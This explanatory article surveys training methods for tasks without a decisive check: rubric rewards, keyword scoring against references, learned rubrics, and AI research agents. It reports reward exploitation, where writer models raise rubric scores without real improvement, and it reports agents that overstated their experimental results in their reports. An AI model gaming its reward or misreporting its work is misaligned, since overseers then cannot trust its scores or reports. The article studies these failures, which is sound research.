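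Developers can combine training with the checker and training with the reward model. The model that trained first on mathematics with the checker, then on conversation with the reward model, had the highest MATH500 score of the 4-billion-parameter models (83.2%) and scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard. But it scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 61.2% from conversation training alone.

The coding gains probably exaggerate how much skill carried over. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of the base model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the smaller version's 58.5%. After training on conversation, it scored 90.2%. A few thousand chat requests are unlikely to have taught it that much programming. More likely, it could already write many of the programs but often failed to answer in a usable form. That explanation doesn't work for MATH500, where only 1.8% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter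 model's answers had correct reasoning but a badly formatted result.

The open-ended scores also depend on the judge. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the models ranked in nearly the same order, but the lead of conversation training over mathematics training on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. The main results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which answered each request once, without extended reasoning. None of the models revised a draft, so the study does not directly test whether skill at finding and fixing their own errors carries over.

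### Rubrics in place of a check

A reward model gives one score for a whole response. A rubric divides the judgement into narrower questions, such as whether a story's ending follows from what came before. A training method called Rubrics as Rewards uses those judgements to improve the model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe how it works:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same request.
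2. A judge, often a larger model, reads each answer alongside the rubric and scores it from 0 to 1.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and reinforces the answers that come out above zero.

If four stories score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the differences from it are 0.2, 0, 0 and -0.2. Once the model has learned to score 0.9 every time, every difference is zero and the model can learn nothing more from the scores, even if the stories are still poor. In one of Motwani's experiments with a fixed rubric, the training score rose nearly to its maximum while an outside judge found no consistent improvement over the original model.

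Motwani and colleagues made two changes. Their judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the answers in pairs, so an answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. Training also starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest:

```
reward = 1/2 × (share beaten on the newest criterion)
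       + 1/2 × (average share beaten on the older criteria)
```

Suppose a story competes with three others. It beats all three on plot and two of them on style, but only one on dialogue, the newest criterion. Its reward is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.58. A model that has learned to do well on the old criteria can still raise its reward considerably by improving the dialogue.

Comparisons still provide a signal after absolute scores level off, because one of the two answers always wins. But each win is another answer's loss, so the average reward in a group is always one half. The training score therefore cannot show whether the stories are getting better, and the researchers need an outside measure.

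On FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred stories from the model trained with the new method to the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the new method scored 80.9 and the fixed rubric 80.3, while the original model scored 77.0. People preferred the new model's writing to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether they would prefer the new method to a fixed rubric. The new method also raised scores by 14.6% on HealthBench, a medical test, where it did better than rubrics written for each question.

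The frozen judge can also help without any training. When the original model wrote several stories and chose the best by comparing every pair, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. In Mirzaei's mathematics tests, a simple vote did as well as the model's own choice or better, but voting doesn't work for stories because no two are the same.

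### Scoring against a reference answer

A judge model is expensive to run thousands of times and may have biases that the writer can exploit. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid using one during training by preparing ordinary code from good example answers:

1. A language model reads a reference answer and lists the key points that any answer must cover.
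2. For each point, it picks out keywords of one or two words. Together these make up about 15% of the reference.
3. It also writes short programs that test features of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight.
4. During training, code looks for the keywords in the new answer and runs the style tests. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

For each key point, the content score compares the keywords in the two texts, in order:

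```
score = length of the longest keyword sequence common to both, in the same order
        / number of keywords in the longer of the two lists
```

Suppose the request concerns a minor burn, and the keywords in the reference are "cool", "running water" and "cover". An answer with "cool" and "cover" in that order scores 2/3. One that has all three but repeats "cool" scores 3/4 because its list has four entries, so repeating keywords lowers the score. But an answer that says never to cool a burn under running water and never to cover it scores 3/3, because the code checks whether the right ideas appear, not whether the answer affirms or denies them. The researchers use three references for each request and take the best match for each point, which allows for some differences in wording.

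On five open-ended benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model averaged 39.8 after this training, compared with 37.3 when trained with a reward model and 37.2 with a rubric judge. Training it simply to imitate example answers gave 38.5 but required ten times as many examples. The differences are small, but the method adds only 0.71% to the computation needed for training with random rewards. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, the keywords and the style tests, so the scoring method mostly rewards resemblance to another model's answers. A developer who wanted to surpass GPT-4o-mini would need better references.

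### Learning what experts do differently

Published books and papers provide many such references, but a scoring method must detect what makes them good, and standard judges often fail to. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed a section from each of a set of well-written research papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared each replacement with the original, they preferred the replacement between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writing model and the judge. With a rubric from GPT-5.6, the replacement won every time.

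The rubric listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that restated the entire paper scored better than one whose author had deliberately left things out. Training on that rubric would have produced more sections that restated the entire paper.

Li and colleagues therefore assumed that the expert's text was better and searched for a rubric that would score it higher. One model wrote rubrics and used them to score both versions. A second model used the cases where the machine version had scored higher to revise the instructions for writing rubrics. Within seven rounds, the experts' average score on papers kept out of this process rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the machine's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded economy and a clear idea of what each section is for.

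The variation in the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 suggests that the rubric measured quality and did not just detect machine writing. The lead was 1.39 points for papers judged high quality, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. A rubric that only detected machine style should have given the experts about the same lead in all three groups.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics. The table gives GPT-5.6's scores on a scale where the human text scores 10. For paper sections, it shows the lowest score from three successive sets of rubrics.

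| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 story continuations. They judged sections of their own papers, so they knew the subject well. The margins are convincing despite the small numbers, but these tests didn't include text from the leading models or the original authors. The claim that a 27-billion-parameter model now writes better than Claude is based on scores from a model judge, which used rubrics from the same process that trained the writing model.

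The researchers' results show how the writer model can exploit those rubrics. After one round of training on paper sections, it scored 11.0 on the first set, above the human authors, but its score on the second set, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets fixed this. On the third set, which it never trained on, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

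The judge's scores also did not reflect an obvious change in style. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words before training to 27 afterwards, compared with 17 in the human originals. When the researchers added a short program that rewarded a more human distribution of sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

The judge's quality matters as much as the rubric's. With the learned rubrics, stronger judges preferred the human text in all three tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge they used in training was also too weak for Wikipedia sections, the task on which the trained writer improved least.

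In a further experiment, they trained the story writer and the rubric writer at the same time, against each other. Eventually the new rubrics could no longer separate human stories from machine ones, even though the machine's stories scored only 6.0 on the earlier fixed rubric, against 10 for the humans. The method is supposed to continue until rubric learning finds no gap, so it can stop because the rubrics have failed, long before the writing is as good as an expert's.

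### AI research as a test case

AI research includes tasks with and without a decisive check. A change meant to speed up a training program can be timed within minutes or hours, but there is no similarly quick measurement for deciding what to investigate or whether the evidence answers the question.

Current systems are good at the first kind. In experiments by the company Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of error. They start from 3,290, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Agents have beaten a human baseline on a task of this kind. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved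 in eight.

A measurable target is not always enough for a loop to succeed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could measure the gain from any method they tried, and spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The agents overstated these results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method.

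Public records of progress are also a reason for caution. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven optimisation problems with long histories of measured progress, including file compression, the chess engine Stockfish and the training of small neural networks. As of August 2026, progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them, although discovery had clearly accelerated in mathematics and software vulnerabilities.

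The best evidence from expert human graders concerns whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

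The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets.

These agents also worked in a loop, because their instructions required them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction after that, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Better reviewers would not have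 helped much, because the existing ones had already found many of the faults.

The study covered only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, so it can't give a general success rate. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have appeared since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

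Research is difficult partly because feedback is slow. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of success and a perfect check recognises success. The chance of at least one success is about 99% in twenty rounds, but about 49% in three. An agent can finish twenty rounds in an afternoon if each takes ten minutes, but only three in six days if each takes two days. A slow check also makes each choice of experiment more important, and choosing experiments was one of the agents' main weaknesses.

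Feedback can also be incomplete. In another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent built benchmarks for testing AI research skills and revised them over ten rounds. It could see how well other models scored. A low score could mean that a benchmark was harder, but also that its tasks were impossible or broken, so model judges reviewed the tasks too. The judges caught one set whose supporting files gave away the answers.

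The agent could run this loop alone, but the benchmark it built was too easy. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored 98.0 on it. On two other benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 and 90.7 when people gave the agent a one-sentence description of what to test, and 65.9 and 84.4 when they gave it detailed instructions and a selection of sources. The size of the effect is uncertain because each benchmark had only ten tasks and the unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose itself. Still, human input helped most when it specified exactly what to measure and how, which the scores could not provide.

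Newer models show similar results on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that staff at their research group do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the rubrics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard the group expects of an employee. These studies do not measure the effect of revision separately.

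### How far a checkable signal goes

In December 2025, ARC Prize argued that current reasoning systems can reliably automate any field of work if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the task provides feedback that a system can verify. According to ARC Prize, this automation needs engineering but no new science. The claim is that these conditions are sufficient, so it doesn't imply that tasks without such feedback are out of reach.

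Results in mathematics and programming since then strongly support the claim, but Owen and Bye's experiment is harder to reconcile with it. The experiment had a measurable target, and the two newer models knew of the human method, but they did not reproduce its full gain. The first condition would explain nothing if every failure counted as a lack of knowledge, so it is not enough to reply that a model may have heard of a method without understanding it well enough to use it. The cost of each experiment, which neither condition mentions, is a better explanation.

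Supporters of rubrics and stronger judges think many more tasks can meet the second condition. Their best precedent is proofs in ordinary language, where model verifiers now catch many errors that only a mathematician could have found before. Motwani and colleagues have supporting evidence from human preferences as well as model scores, and the checklist experiment in *RefineBench* shows how much a model can improve an essay once someone has listed what it should contain.

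When tests exist, replacing them with a judge can make the trained model worse. Li and colleagues built a loop that writes practice conversations for training a coding model and normally runs programs against tests to decide which conversations to keep. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these conversations solved 42.8% of a set of contest problems, up from 36.8% before training. When a language model judged the programs instead, the trained model solved only 28.0%, fewer than before training. That judge had correct solutions to compare the programs with, which a judge of essays or research plans would lack.

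A reliable judge also helps only if the model can act on its criticisms. Adding a missing argument to a legal essay is a small change, and most large models can make it when told what is missing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, addressing the criticisms required new data or a different design, but the agents kept what they had. Rubrics may therefore make the loop useful for essays and advice sooner than for research.

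ARC Prize also points out that building verifiers is expensive, specialised work, and that many problems AI could in principle automate are not yet worth the cost. Rubrics learned from published writing reduce that cost because experts have already written the examples. They work only where good examples are plentiful and experts' work is still better than the model's.
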